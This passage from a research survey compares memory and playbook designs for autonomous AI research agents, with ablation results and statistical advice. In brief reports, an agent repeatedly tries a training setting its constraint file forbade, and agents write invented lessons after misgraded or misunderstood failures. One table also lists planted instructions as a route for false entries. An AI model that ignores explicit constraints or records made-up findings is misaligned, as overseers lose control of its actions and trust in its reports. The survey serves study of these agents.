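Losing the log did nearly five times as much damage as losing the note, so access to exact evidence mattered more here than the summary. A note of a few kilobytes can identify the best program but is too small to contain it, so if the latest experiment goes badly, an agent without the log has to rebuild the better program from a description. Always giving the agent the best program recovered a bit over a third of the loss. Recovering the rest depended on letting the agent choose what to read, which might be an error message from a failed run or the second-best program.

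Putting the entire history in the prompt also gives the agent all the evidence, but this version did worse than full LabBook and cost more than twice as much. The agent evidently made better use of a few records it had asked for than of the entire history.

Two of the nine tasks account for about four fifths of the drop in performance, whether the log or the note is removed. The versions must have performed fairly similarly on the other seven. Yuan and colleagues don't report repeated runs of this ablation, so the note's advantage of 0.019 could be partly luck. The log's advantage is large enough to take more seriously, though it might not appear in a campaign on an easy problem.

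### How LabBook recovered an old program

One of those two tasks is a version of the Heilbronn problem. The agent must place 13 points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, relative to the area the points enclose. The points form 286 triangles, and moving one point to enlarge the smallest triangle often makes another too small. The score compares the result with a reference value, and a score of 1 would mean the two are equal.

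Early in a long run on this task, the agent tried arranging the points with threefold symmetry, and the program crashed because the agent had supplied nine bounds for ten parameters. The agent wrote in its note, "Pure implementation bug, idea untested." It corrected the bounds in the next program, and the best score rose from 0.8827 to 0.8942.

At iteration 33, the agent reached 0.9452 with a program that combined several optimisation methods. Its next 43 attempts did not improve on that score. By iteration 50, the note labelled this program "THE ANCHOR" and listed half a dozen directions as ruled out. It also included one reason for the failures: adding more search methods used up the time limit before the original ones could finish.

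At iteration 77, the agent requested CODE(33). It kept the old program's core and added two methods, one that gradually raised a target for the smallest triangle and one that moved the points at random before refining them again. The score rose by only 0.2%, to 0.9473, but the example shows how the two stores work together. The agent used the note to choose which of 76 programs to fetch, and the log supplied the code exactly as it had run 44 iterations earlier.

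### Engram and the case for the summary

Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization*, reached the opposite result with a similar design. Their system, Engram, runs a series of agents. Each one experiments until it decides to stop, then saves its code, results and output in an Archive. It also adds a summary of what it tried, what it learned, what didn't work and what to do next to a shared Research Digest. The next agent starts with an empty context window, reads the Digest, and consults the Archive as needed.

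The main test was to copy data from one cloud region to many others as cheaply as possible. Each version had ten runs with OpenAI's o3 in February 2026, each limited to 100 evaluations.

| Version | Average best cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Full Engram | $664.8 |
| Digest but no Archive | $667.3 |
| Archive but no Digest | $682.0 |
| Each agent passes on only its best code | $700.3 |
| One agent that summarises its own history | $765.7 |
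| One agent without summaries | $902.6 |

The summary mattered more in Engram's test, where removing the Digest added $17.2 to the average cost and removing the Archive added only $2.5. Karimi and colleagues suggest that an agent can quickly learn where the work stands from the Digest, whereas working out an earlier agent's reasoning from raw output wastes its context window. The result may also differ from LabBook's because the agents do different amounts of work in each step. A LabBook agent writes one program at a time and needs the exact code of the program it builds on. An Engram agent runs many experiments, so it can probably rebuild a piece of code, but it can't ask a predecessor why an idea seemed worth pursuing. The two tests also used different models, and Engram's covered only one problem, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

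In one run, the Digest helped an agent make use of an idea that had looked like a failure from its scores alone. The best plan so far cost $772. An agent then tried to restate the task as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form that specialised software can solve, but the cost jumped to $1,104 and the next agent made no progress. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, a 2026 account by one of Engram's developers, explains that the Digest had preserved the reason for trying the idea as well as the scores, so the following agent could see what was missing. That agent shrank the problem until the software could handle it, and the cost fell to $644.

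Engram's agents only append to the Digest, so an old summary stays even if a later agent disproves it. The instructions reduce this risk by telling agents to treat past failures as information, not as prohibitions. In one run, two agents had marked a routing method as ineffective, and a later agent tested it again before giving up on it. The Digest also grows with every agent, and Karimi and colleagues leave pruning to future work.

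Summarising its own history, as automatic compaction does, helped the single agent. But the last two rows of the table show that the agent still did worse than a series of fresh agents that received only the best code.

### Free text or a fixed schema

A campaign produces some information that has to be exact, such as an experiment's score or a job's identifier, and some that doesn't fit easily into fields, such as the reason a method failed. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) separates the two completely. The system runs experiments on Meta's recommendation models, which can take days to train. Scripts write the state of each experiment to files with a fixed schema, because one wrong field could derail an expensive run. Results go into an append-only history. The playbook is a plain text document that the agent reads at the start of each session.

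Every model has its own playbook, with six categories of knowledge:

- the important files, classes and functions
- the conventions for adding configuration settings
- the exact command for validating a change, and what its output should look like
- the recipe for submitting a training job, including hardware and software versions
- dead ends, with the cause of each error and its fix
- strategies that have worked repeatedly

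Five of these categories are useful even if no experiment improves the model, because they save agents from relearning how to run experiments. The categories also serve as a checklist when the team starts on a new model, since it copies the headings from an existing playbook and fills in the details.

Playbooks record dead ends as explicit "DO NOT" instructions, and the one that Li and colleagues examined most closely listed 19 in a table. They read 31 session transcripts and found that agents followed these instructions but seldom consulted the numerical data stored alongside them. A confidence score may be easy for a program to sort, but it won't change what an agent does unless something turns it into an instruction.

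The team measured the playbook's effect by counting major fixes, meaning steps spent recovering from operational failures such as a rejected job or the wrong hardware. In a series of 31 experiment iterations on one model, the average fell from 4.0 major fixes per iteration at the start to 1.3 between iterations 5 and 20. The team then replaced the model's baseline, and the next five iterations all had operational problems. Once the playbook covered the new setup, the average fell to 0.5, and five of the last six iterations needed no major fix.

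There was no comparison run without a playbook, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes to the system or from easier experiments. But the relapse suggests that the knowledge was specific to the setup. Some research findings didn't carry over either. Six ideas in a row that had helped the old baseline failed on the new one, and the agent concluded that the new model already captured what they added.

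Auto-RecSys accepts playbook updates without a formal check. Li and colleagues say this has caused no visible harm because dead ends record failures that really happened, which makes them "correct by construction". But an instruction based on a real failure can stay in the playbook after the cause is gone, as AlphaLab's ban on CUTLASS did. If each dead-end entry recorded its setup and date, a program could mark it for review when the baseline changes.

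### Letting the agent design its own memory

In *Organon* (October 2026), an agent can revise its own memory along with the rest of its search procedure. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, ran it on 21 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, allowing 100 attempts per task, and found nine kinds of memory in the results:

| Kind of memory | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Curated lessons | Findings that the agent keeps rewriting and gives to every worker |
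| Attempt reports | Each worker's account of its change, often with the score |
| Lineage history | The origin of a program and the edits already tried on it |
| Outcome digests | Recent attempts and their gain or loss |
| Elite knowledge | Reasoning or code from the best programs in other lines |
| Structured knowledge | Topic labels, measured gains and families of methods |
| Measurement memory | Repeated scores and results for individual cases |
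| Solution memory | The best solution itself, stored as data |
| Search-behaviour memory | Where the system spent its attempts and time |

Solution memory helped in a task to pack 26 circles into a square. Organon had been saving only programs, and its best program depended on elapsed time, so running it again gave slightly different results. After 17 attempts without progress, the agent stored the centres and radii of the best arrangement and gave them to every later worker as a starting point. The sum of the radii rose from 2.6287 to 2.6353. In a campaign with random or time-dependent code, the log should include the trained model or the solution as well as the script.

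Several of Organon's memories failed without any error message. On one task, the digest saved only the first line of each worker's report, which was always the same sentence about verification, so the digest contained no findings. On another, workers wrote their topic labels in a form that the parser didn't recognise, so the code meant to favour new topics ran on empty data. The agent discovered these faults by looking at what its components had produced. A person running a campaign can do the same by opening a Worker's full prompt and checking that the findings are there.

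Organon scored 20.5% higher than the best competing system on a set of ten programming contests, but two competitors did better on circle packing. Since the agent changed its memory, search strategy and tools together, these results don't show how much the memory contributed. Ahmed and colleagues leave the ablation that would measure this to future work.

### Stores shared by parallel agents

When several agents rewrite a shared document at once, two can also read the same version and each write a new one, and the second to save may erase the first one's findings. AlphaLab avoids this by letting only the Strategist edit the playbook, which causes the delays described earlier. Separate entries are easier to combine, and ACE's program can merge several sets of bullets at once. In Auto-RecSys, each experiment has its own state file, so parallel sessions don't try to change the same file.

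Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, go further and remove the central Strategist. Their system, published in May 2026 and run mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, normally uses three analyst agents and six experiment agents. They organise themselves into teams and share a store that contains:

- the best model so far, with instructions for reproducing it
- a log of every finished experiment, including failures
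- a forum where agents propose experiments and comment on each other's ideas
- each team's queue, hypotheses and registry of dead ends

Any agent can read all of this, including other teams' registries. In each cycle, an agent reads the store, does its job and writes back the result, so other agents can use a discovery without waiting for a Strategist's next turn. Agents also keep private memory files. If an improvement is small enough to be noise, an experiment agent repeats the run with a different random seed before the result replaces the best model.

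Starting from Karpathy's autoresearch code, AutoScientists reached about 0.978 bits per byte after 34 experiments, while a single agent running autoresearch needed 65. The comparison gives both systems the same number of experiments but doesn't equalize model calls, and AutoScientists used more tokens.

An ablation gives some idea of what the shared store contributed. One version keeps the store but prevents agents from commenting on each other's proposals and results. Another removes both the store and the commenting, so each agent works alone with its own memory.

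| Task and measure | Full system | Shared store, no comments | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |
| Communication between cells, odds ratio (higher is better) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Heart side effects of drugs, classification score (higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Drug binding in blood plasma, correlation (higher is better) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |

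The full system did best on all four tasks, and on cell communication, agents working alone got less than half its score. But on the two drug tasks, agents that shared a store and couldn't comment did worse than agents working alone. This may be chance, since Gao and colleagues give only one score per version, or it may be that a shared store spreads weak ideas as easily as good ones when agents can't object to them.

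A list of dead ends isn't enough by itself, either. In another test, AutoScientists and a single autoresearch agent started from the same tuned model and the same file of failed directions. AutoScientists accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, though one of the seven only recalibrated the starting score for noise. The single agent accepted none in 100. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values and never proposed swapping the order of two operations, the change that gave AutoScientists its first gain.

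Even with a good shared store, an agent can't know what others are currently doing unless they record it before they start. In one Organon run, four of eight simultaneous workers made the same change, and all four got worse results. The agent then ran at most three workers at a time and wrote each one's instructions just before it started, so that they included the latest results.

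## Measuring what memory adds over a fresh start

A memory can help agents reach a good result sooner, finish with a better one, or stop repeating failures, and one gain can appear without the others. Suppose a campaign with a playbook reaches 0.98 bits per byte after 10 experiments, a campaign without one gets there after 30, and both finish at 0.97 after 50. The playbook saved 20 experiments in reaching 0.98, but a comparison of final scores would show no difference. That saving matters to a laboratory that can run only 15 experiments, but it matters little to one that always runs all 50 and keeps the best model.

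### AlphaLab's playbook and the spread between runs

Hogan and colleagues tested AlphaLab's playbook by running one GPT-5.2 campaign on the language-model problem with the playbook disabled. The best model scored 0.9941 bits per byte, compared with 0.9697 in the campaign with the playbook. They attribute the 0.024 gap to lessons that Workers had to relearn, such as "disable torch.compile" and "use byte tokenization".

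Hogan and colleagues also ran the experimental phase of the full system four more times, with the same harness, exploration notes and data. Including the original campaign, the five results were 0.964, 0.970, 1.006, 1.011 and 1.020, with a mean of 0.994 and a standard deviation of 0.025. The campaign without a playbook therefore did as well as the average campaign with one, and better than three of the five. It looked worse only because they had compared it with the second-best of the five.

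So this ablation doesn't establish a gain. It doesn't rule one out either, since the single run without a playbook may have been lucky too. Settling the question would take repeated runs of both versions. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The number of runs needed for each version is then roughly

*n* ≈ 16 × (σ / Δ)²

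where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. With σ = 0.025 and Δ = 0.024, *n* is about 17. Each repeat of the experimental phase cost $50 to $70 in model calls, so 34 runs would cost about $1,700 to $2,400, plus the processors. Hogan and colleagues spent about $2,500 on model calls for all the runs in their paper.

Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of runs you need. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about 9 runs per agent to detect an improvement of two percentage points, and 36 to detect one point. Some tests are noisier and require more runs. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports a median improvement over rival methods of 3.4 points across nine papers on self-improving agents. Detecting that margin takes 5 runs per method on a set of spreadsheet tasks and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.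 Detecting a margin of 1.2 points takes 33 and 181 runs, respectively.

A laboratory that only wants a good model needs far fewer runs. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a few attempts are enough when the goal is to pick the best program among them, while ranking two configurations takes tens of runs. Running AlphaLab three times and keeping the best model may well be a better use of money than an ablation, provided the result isn't credited to the playbook.

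Even with enough runs, the AlphaLab test would be limited in two ways. First, Hogan and colleagues removed only the playbook, so the Strategist presumably still received the leaderboard and the debriefs. If so, both systems had records of earlier experiments, and the difference between them was much smaller than that between a system with memory and one starting fresh. Second, they report only the final score of the campaign without the playbook. AlphaLab's scores usually levelled off well before the end, so a playbook that helped only over the first 15 experiments could easily make no difference to the score at experiment 50.

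### Removing ReASearch's memory

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that memory improves the final result. In its system, ReASearch, a single agent decides what to change, when to test it, and when to return to an earlier version. The agent's memory is a file called lessons.md and a tree of the versions it has tried, and the ablation removes both. The results below use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent.

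| Task and measure | Full ReASearch | Without memory | Before optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025), % correct | 52.00 | 49.33 | 46.00 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, % of tasks completed | 53.33 | 48.15 | 35.56 |
| ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, % correct | 50.0 | 39.2 | – |

On the mathematics and command-line tasks, the agent rewrote the instructions for another model and was scored on that model's performance. On the puzzles, it wrote programs to solve them. Full ReASearch did best on all three, but some of the gaps are stronger evidence than others. The mathematics gap is four answers out of 150, from 30 problems with five tries each, while the puzzle gap is about 13 out of 120. Li, Liu and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied between runs for the version without memory.

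A second test used a different version of the Heilbronn problem from the one LabBook's agent worked on, with 11 to 15 points in a square. Removing the memory shrank the smallest triangle by 9% with 11 points, and the loss grew with every point added, reaching 21% with 15. This is consistent with memory mattering more in harder searches. Li, Liu and colleagues say that removing the ability to run Python code hurt results slightly more on this problem, but in their figures removing the memory hurt more at three of the five point counts.

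These results show that lessons and a search tree together can improve the final result, but not how much the lessons contribute alone. None of the tasks involved training a model, the kind of work closest to AlphaLab's campaigns. ReASearch did train small language models in a separate comparison with Claude Code, which followed Karpathy's autoresearch instructions. Their average scores were 0.976 and 0.974 bits per byte, too close to separate. ReASearch did better on the other four training tasks, but the two systems differ in more than their memory.

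Li, Liu and colleagues also compared ways of writing the lessons. A simple instruction to record what worked, what didn't and what to try next did about as well as detailed instructions for each task, and sometimes about 1% better. The detailed instructions could lead to rigid or noisy summaries. The comparison used prompt-writing tasks, where lessons seldom depend on a particular machine or time limit, so the result is weak evidence that a research playbook can leave such conditions out.

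The clearest sign of a faster start comes from a run that began with another run's lessons. The earlier run had trained a language model to 0.969 bits per byte. A new agent read the earlier run's lessons.md, changed the training script accordingly, and started at 0.977 instead of the usual 0.998 or so. That is close to the 0.976 that ReASearch runs without this help reached on average by the time they finished.

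This was one run, and Li, Liu and colleagues don't give its final score. Copying the earlier run's best training script would have been a simpler way to get the same head start, because the new agent would have started at about 0.969. Written lessons are more useful when the new problem differs enough that the old script doesn't apply.

### Paired runs in Continual AutoResearch

Continual AutoResearch (Qin et al., 2026) tests that harder case. An agent works through a series of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes for each. In the persistent condition, one session covers the whole series, so the agent keeps its conversation, files, code and results. In the reset condition, every task starts with a new session and an empty workspace. The model, tasks, data and time limits are the same in both. The first task in each series doesn't count, because the agent has no experience yet in either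 condition. This leaves 32 tasks per agent.

The tasks fall into nine families: three with synthetic data, one in which the agent must find a formula, three in forecasting, and two with ordinary tables of data. The tasks are similar enough for experience to help but not for an old answer to work unchanged. In one synthetic family, for example, every task has a variable that switches between two prediction rules, but the rules change between tasks. Remembering to look for a switch should therefore help an agent, but copying the rules from an earlier task won't. Qin and colleagues gave the public datasets neutral names so that agents couldn't recognise them and recall a known solution.

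The agent can submit many solutions and must choose one as final. After the run, the evaluator scores all of them on hidden test data, on a scale where higher is better and 1 is perfect. For speed, Qin and colleagues use the area under the curve of the best score so far:

*U* = (1/*B*) ∫₀ᴮ *r*(*t*) d*t*

Here *B* is the time budget and *r*(*t*) is the best hidden score among the solutions submitted by time *t*, or zero before the first valid solution. Suppose two agents with a 30-minute budget each submit a solution worth 0.8 and never improve it, one after 6 minutes and the other after 15. The first gets 0.8 × 24/30 = 0.64 and the second gets 0.8 × 15/30 = 0.40. They differ by 24 points on a scale of 100, although their final results are identical.

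The table gives the gain of the persistent agent over the reset agent, in points on that scale, and the average time each took to reach a valid solution.

| Agent | Gain in search efficiency | Gain in final result | Minutes to first valid solution, persistent / reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 | 9.5 / 18.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 | 7.7 / 16.3 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 | 7.7 / 11.1 |
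| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 | 6.1 / 8.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 8.4 / 9.2 |

All five agents searched more efficiently with their experience, but for four of them the final result changed by less than a point. The persistent agents' best solutions led those of the reset agents by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the budget, 15.7 at the halfway mark, 6.5 at three quarters and 1.2 at the deadline. Much of the early lead exists because an agent with no valid solution scores zero, and many of the reset agents had probably submitted nothing by the quarter mark, 7.5 minutes in.

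### Where the head start came from

Qin and colleagues recalculated the efficiency gains to find out what produced them. When they compared equal numbers of valid solutions from each pair of runs, Sonnet 4.6 kept a gain of 6.5 points and no other agent kept more than 1.7. Measuring from each run's first valid solution gave similar results. When they also subtracted that solution's score, the gain was slightly negative for every agent. With experience, the agents reached a first valid solution sooner, and that solution was sometimes better, but they were no better at improving it.

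Even Sonnet's gain in final results came mostly from two task families. It gained 41.2 points on the formula-finding tasks and 18.5 on one forecasting family, but an average of only about 1.2 across the other seven. With its experience, Sonnet averaged 77.9 overall, below the 79.9 that Opus 5 averaged from a fresh start. As in AlphaLab, changing the model improved results more than adding a memory. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had the best fresh-start results of the five models, so they had less room to improve.

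Most of these figures come from one pair of runs each. Qin and colleagues repeated the full comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol only, and its efficiency gain varied by up to 7.1 points. That variation is much smaller than the gains for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6, but larger than the average gain for GPT-5.6-Sol or GPT-5.4. The agreement among five agents is better evidence than any one of the smaller gains.

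The benefit of memory also depends on the time limit. On one family of synthetic tasks, Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes per task. With more time, persistent experience improved the first solution by more, perhaps because the agent had learned more from the longer earlier tasks. But the advantage in efficiency and final result shrank, because the reset agent had more time to catch up. This suggests that memory is most useful when each new problem gets little time.

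More experience isn't always better. GPT-5.4 worked on a weather-forecasting task after two, four or six earlier tasks. Its first solution was better than a fresh agent's by 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points respectively, but its final solution was never better. After six tasks, its search efficiency was 31.4 points worse. Each result comes from a single run, so the size of the efficiency drop may be partly chance.

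None of these gains measures the value of a playbook, because the persistent agent kept its whole session, including every program it had written. In one forecasting series, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that a new task had the same structure as the last one, reused its complete training pipeline, and adjusted the weights of the models in it. Its first solution had an error of 0.532, while the reset agent's final solution had an error of 0.596. The agent benefited from having working code, and a playbook would have contained only a description of that code.

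*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of memory on tasks that experts had checked, and measured each system's gain separately from what the model could already do. Keeping earlier work in the prompt beat the systems designed to manage memory, so a playbook could do worse than persistent sessions. However, in LabBook's ablation, Yuan and colleagues found that a short note with a searchable log beat the full history. The length of the history probably matters, as does whether the agent can still retrieve the exact code.

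### Relevant, unrelated and missing cards

Qin and colleagues also ran a smaller test that comes much closer to a playbook. Every task began with a fresh session, and an agent could receive nothing from earlier work except a set of insight cards, which agents had written after previous experiments. Each card recorded a claim, the evidence for it, the agent's confidence, the scope, a recommended action, and the conditions under which it might fail.

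One agent received cards from earlier tasks in the same series, a second received cards from unrelated series, and a third received none. The unrelated cards serve as a placebo. If cards help only because they encourage an agent to plan or submit something early, unrelated cards should help as much as relevant ones.

The test covered four agents on four energy data forecasting tasks. In the table, the final-result columns compare each set of cards with no cards, and the last two columns compare relevant cards with unrelated ones.

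| Agent | Final result, relevant cards | Final result, unrelated cards | First solution, relevant minus unrelated | Search efficiency, relevant minus unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +2.6 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +0.3 | +3.5 | +3.9 | −27.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +14.7 | +14.9 | −2.9 | +25.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.0 | +4.8 | +5.9 | −0.9 |

Sonnet 4.6's final results improved by 14.7 points when it had cards with relevant findings and by 14.9 points when it had cards from other problems, so the specific content of the cards apparently made no difference to its final results. Without the unrelated cards for comparison, the test would have looked like a success. Some of the unrelated cards came from other forecasting problems, so they may have contained generally useful habits, such as checking for a seasonal pattern. It's also possible that Sonnet's runs without cards were unlucky.

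Relevant cards improved the first solution for three of the four agents. On a solar power task, an agent running in OpenAI's Codex read in its cards that a seasonal pattern plus a simple correction had worked before. The old pattern repeated every 96 steps, but the agent found that the new data repeated every 288 and changed the period before fitting the model. Its first forecast had an error of 0.545, compared with 1.406 for an agent with unrelated cards. Their final errors were closer, at 0.413 and 0.477. In another case, cards that closely matched the new data led Sonnet towards a weaker type of model.

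The efficiency figures are large and point in both directions, as they would in a few noisy runs whether or not the cards mattered. Four tasks per agent are too few to conclude that relevant findings never improve a final result. The test does show that comparing against agents with no memory is not enough. A playbook test should also include agents given a document of the same length about a different problem, or a page of general advice.

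### Whether memory prevents repeated failures

Final scores are a poor measure of repeated failures, because an agent can crash ten times and still find a good solution. Hogan and colleagues argue that AlphaLab's playbook keeps Workers from repeating known mistakes, but they don't report how often experiments failed in the campaign without it. Major fixes fell in Auto-RecSys, but that result also lacks a comparison with runs without memory.

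Qin and colleagues counted failed attempts with and without persistent experience. With it, the share of Sonnet 4.6's attempts that failed fell from 30.7% to 7.7%, and Kimi K3's fell from 11.4% to 1.8%. The shares for Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 changed by less than two percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol's rose from 1.7% to 8.3%, while it made about half as many attempts. The agents with high failure rates had the most to gain from remembering how to produce a valid submission.

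These counts include every failure, repeated or not, and come from full sessions. A written warning may have less effect, because an agent can read it and still do what it forbids. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system in which a researcher maintained a file of constraints and known findings between runs. The file explicitly prohibited training for 100 epochs (passes through the data), but the agent tried it at least six more times over several runs.

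Researchers can measure repeated failures directly from a campaign's experimental log. A program or a person labels each failed experiment with its cause, then counts how many failures had a cause that was already in the log. Dividing this count by the total number of experiments keeps the comparison fair when one version of the agent runs more of them. The labels should distinguish a crash from a poor result, since trying a poor method again under new conditions may be reasonable.

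### A checklist for a memory ablation

An ablation can also show a gain that doesn't exist. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026), by Son, Han and colleagues, describes a question-answering system of several agents, running on Qwen3.5 models, that stores its reasoning and retrieves it when a similar question arrives. Earlier ablations seemed to show that this memory helped. After Son, Han and colleagues corrected a series of errors, eight comparisons with about 100 questions per version gave a gain of 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to +4.6.

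Their conditions for a valid test are about question answering, but with small changes they also apply to a research campaign. The checklist below adapts them and adds lessons from the experiments above.

1. **Choose work in which earlier results can help.** In most question-answering tests, each question comes with its own evidence, so the answer to one is no use for the next. Son and colleagues found that their memory had anything to retrieve for only 24% of questions, and in some of those cases it had merely matched the standard instructions around the question. A campaign on one objective passes this condition easily. A set of unrelated coding problems may not.

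2. **Confirm that the agents read the memory.** Son and colleagues discovered that their system had been saving its reasoning in a place that nothing ever read. Both versions in every earlier ablation had run without memory, so the benefit they had seen must have come from something else. They recommend a counter for each component, which the summary of every run must show to be above zero. For a playbook, a program can search the saved prompts for its text. It should be present in one version and absent from the other, because checking only for its absence would also pass a system whose memory was broken.

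3. **Start every run with an empty memory.** When Son and colleagues repeated a test, the system could retrieve its own answers from last time. In one run, all 100 questions already had stored reasoning. On one dataset, scores rose with each repeat in all six groups of runs, and clearing the memory lowered the score from 0.295 to 0.228. In a campaign, findings can also survive in the workspace, in the code's version history or in a coding agent's own memory file. An AlphaLab run that reuses an old workspace would inherit any warnings that the Supervisor had added to domain_knowledge.md.

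4. **Change only the memory.** The switch that turned off Son and colleagues' memory also changed where the program ran and where it got its evidence. In one comparison, memory seemed to add 37 percentage points. They had corrected the code that reads the chosen letter in a multiple-choice answer, but in only one version. With the same code in both, the gain was 1 point. The remedy is to compare the requests that the two versions send to the model, which should differ in exactly one field. AlphaLab's practice of copying one finished harness to every run also helps.

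5. **Alternate the two versions.** Son and colleagues ran the version with memory first in all eight comparisons. Their servers slowed down by a factor of about 3.5 over several days, and the version without memory gave up on 20 questions, compared with 1 for the other. They can't say whether the order, the time of day or the missing memory was responsible. Campaigns that share processors have the same problem. In AlphaLab, the noise from competing jobs was about twice the supposed effect of the playbook, so the two versions should take turns on the same machines.

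6. **Decide in advance how to score failures.** On one further dataset, an outage stopped 17 questions from reaching the version without memory. Counting them as wrong gave memory a lead of 7.1 points. Leaving out every question that had failed in either version turned this into a deficit of 0.6. Son and colleagues had excluded the dataset because it overlapped with three others. If they had included it, the overall gain would have become statistically significant because of a server fault. A research campaign needs a similar rule for experiments that crash because of the machine and for those that crash because of the agent's code.

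7. **Repeat both versions and measure the spread.** Son and colleagues first estimated their uncertainty by resampling the questions within a single run, which made it look about half as large as it was. Repeated runs gave a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points on two datasets. Once they cleared the memory before each run, it fell below 1 point, so much of the apparent noise was probably old answers accumulating. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) averages five runs without memory and compares every method with that average. This is cheaper than a new control for each method, but an unlucky set of five would make all the methods look better at once.

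8. **Record the whole run and include a placebo.** Saving the best score after every experiment makes it possible to see a lead that has disappeared by the end. Giving some agents an unrelated playbook separates the value of the findings from the effect of having any document at all. Neither step reveals which entries helped. For that, *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) uses randomised experiments on the lessons in a playbook.

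## How false findings get into a playbook

A playbook that fails to help may contain entries that are untrue. Agents seldom make these up from nothing. Usually there was a real experiment, and something went wrong between the run and the sentence in the playbook. Each kind of mistake leaves a different trace:

| Route into the playbook | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| Faulty measurement | A score that is impossible, no better than guessing, or far better than anything before it |
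| Noise | A single comparison, with a gain smaller than the spread between identical runs |
| Imagined failure | A problem that doesn't appear in the log |
| Overstated scope | "Always", "never" or a whole family of methods, after tests in one setup |
| Broken implementation | A crash, or a score worse than a trivial method gets |
| Outdated software | A warning without a version or a date |
| Planted text | An instruction with no experiment behind it |

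### Faulty measurement

The leaderboard in GPT-5.2's language-model campaign mixed scores from smoke tests (quick trial runs) and full runs. Hogan and colleagues report that full runs scored about 0.98 to 1.21 bits per byte and smoke tests about 8.0, which is what a model gets by guessing at random among the 256 possible values of a byte. A good network with only a smoke-test score listed would therefore rank below a poor one with a full-run score, and a Strategist that relied on the ranking would record the wrong winner. Here the Strategist noticed the problem and wrote a warning.

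The same fault was harder to see in GPT-5.2's traffic campaign, because the error on a smoke test can look ordinary. A smoke test there covers 10 forecasts and a full evaluation covers 6,034, so the harness should save the number of forecasts with every score to show which kind of run produced it.

A campaign on electricity data had the opposite problem, scores that were too good. GPT-5.2 reported an error of 21.82 for a combination of models and 89.19 for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. Hogan and colleagues considered both errors suspiciously low and suspected data leakage, meaning that the models' inputs had included information about the values they were supposed to predict. AlphaLab flagged the scores in its progress reports but didn't exclude them. Leakage is especially likely to produce a false playbook entry because an agent has less reason to investigate a good score than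 a crash.

A smaller model, GPT-5.1-mini, never managed to calculate the language-model score at all. Training code normally reports a model's loss in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, and the conversion is

bits per byte = loss in nats per token × log₂(*e*) / bytes per token

where log₂(*e*) is about 1.44. In 33 experiments, GPT-5.1-mini produced values from zero to infinity. It eventually diagnosed the problem in its own playbook, but by then it had spent its budget. Such values are at least obviously wrong. If a Worker had only forgotten the factor of 1.44, a true score of 1.01 would have appeared as 0.70, and the playbook would have credited some innocent design choice with beating Opus 4.6's best result of 0.758.

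The CUDA harness contained an error that would have let wrong kernels pass as correct. It used PyTorch's torch.allclose to check that a kernel's output matched the correct output to within a tolerance. The function scales part of that tolerance to the reference value, and the code passed the new kernel's output as the reference. Hogan and colleagues say this made the check "trivially permissive". Swapping the two arguments would normally loosen the check only slightly, so there may have been another fault. The Critic caught the error before the experiments began. Otherwise, a kernel that skipped part of the calculation could have entered the playbook as a valid speedup.

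An evaluator can also mark correct work as wrong. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied web-browsing agents that ran on GPT-5-mini and wrote lessons after each task. Because of bugs, the benchmark's evaluators marked some correct answers as wrong, and the agents then invented lessons to explain the failures.

Even when a fail is justified, the agent can learn a false lesson if it misunderstands why it failed. In one task on a shopping site, the agent had to find something to relieve jaw clenching, and the expected answer was a mouth guard. The agent advised seeing a dentist and failed. It then stored a lesson about gathering patient details before giving medical guidance, which does not help with finding products in a shop.

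### Noise

A correct measurement can still mislead if it varies from run to run. Suppose a campaign tests twenty changes that have no effect at all. Each change gets one run, compared with one baseline run of its own, and the Strategist records it as helpful if it does better by at least one standard deviation of the difference between two such runs. With normally distributed noise, a useless change passes this test with probability 0.159, so

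expected false entries = 20 × 0.159 ≈ 3.2

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.159)²⁰ ≈ 0.97

Suppose the campaign runs each change and each baseline three times, compares the averages, and keeps the same threshold in bits per byte. The standard deviation of the difference falls by a factor of √3, so the threshold now equals 1.73 standard deviations. A useless change then passes with probability 0.042. The expected number of false entries drops to about 0.8, though the chance of at least one is still 57%. This takes 120 runs instead of 40, far more than the 50 experiments in an AlphaLab campaign.

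An agent may use a much lower threshold than this, as the Worker did when it explained a gain of under 0.005 in Opus 4.6's best language model. If AlphaLab's noise of about 0.05 bits per byte is the standard deviation of one run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A Strategist that recorded every gain of at least 0.005 would then accept about nine of the twenty useless changes.

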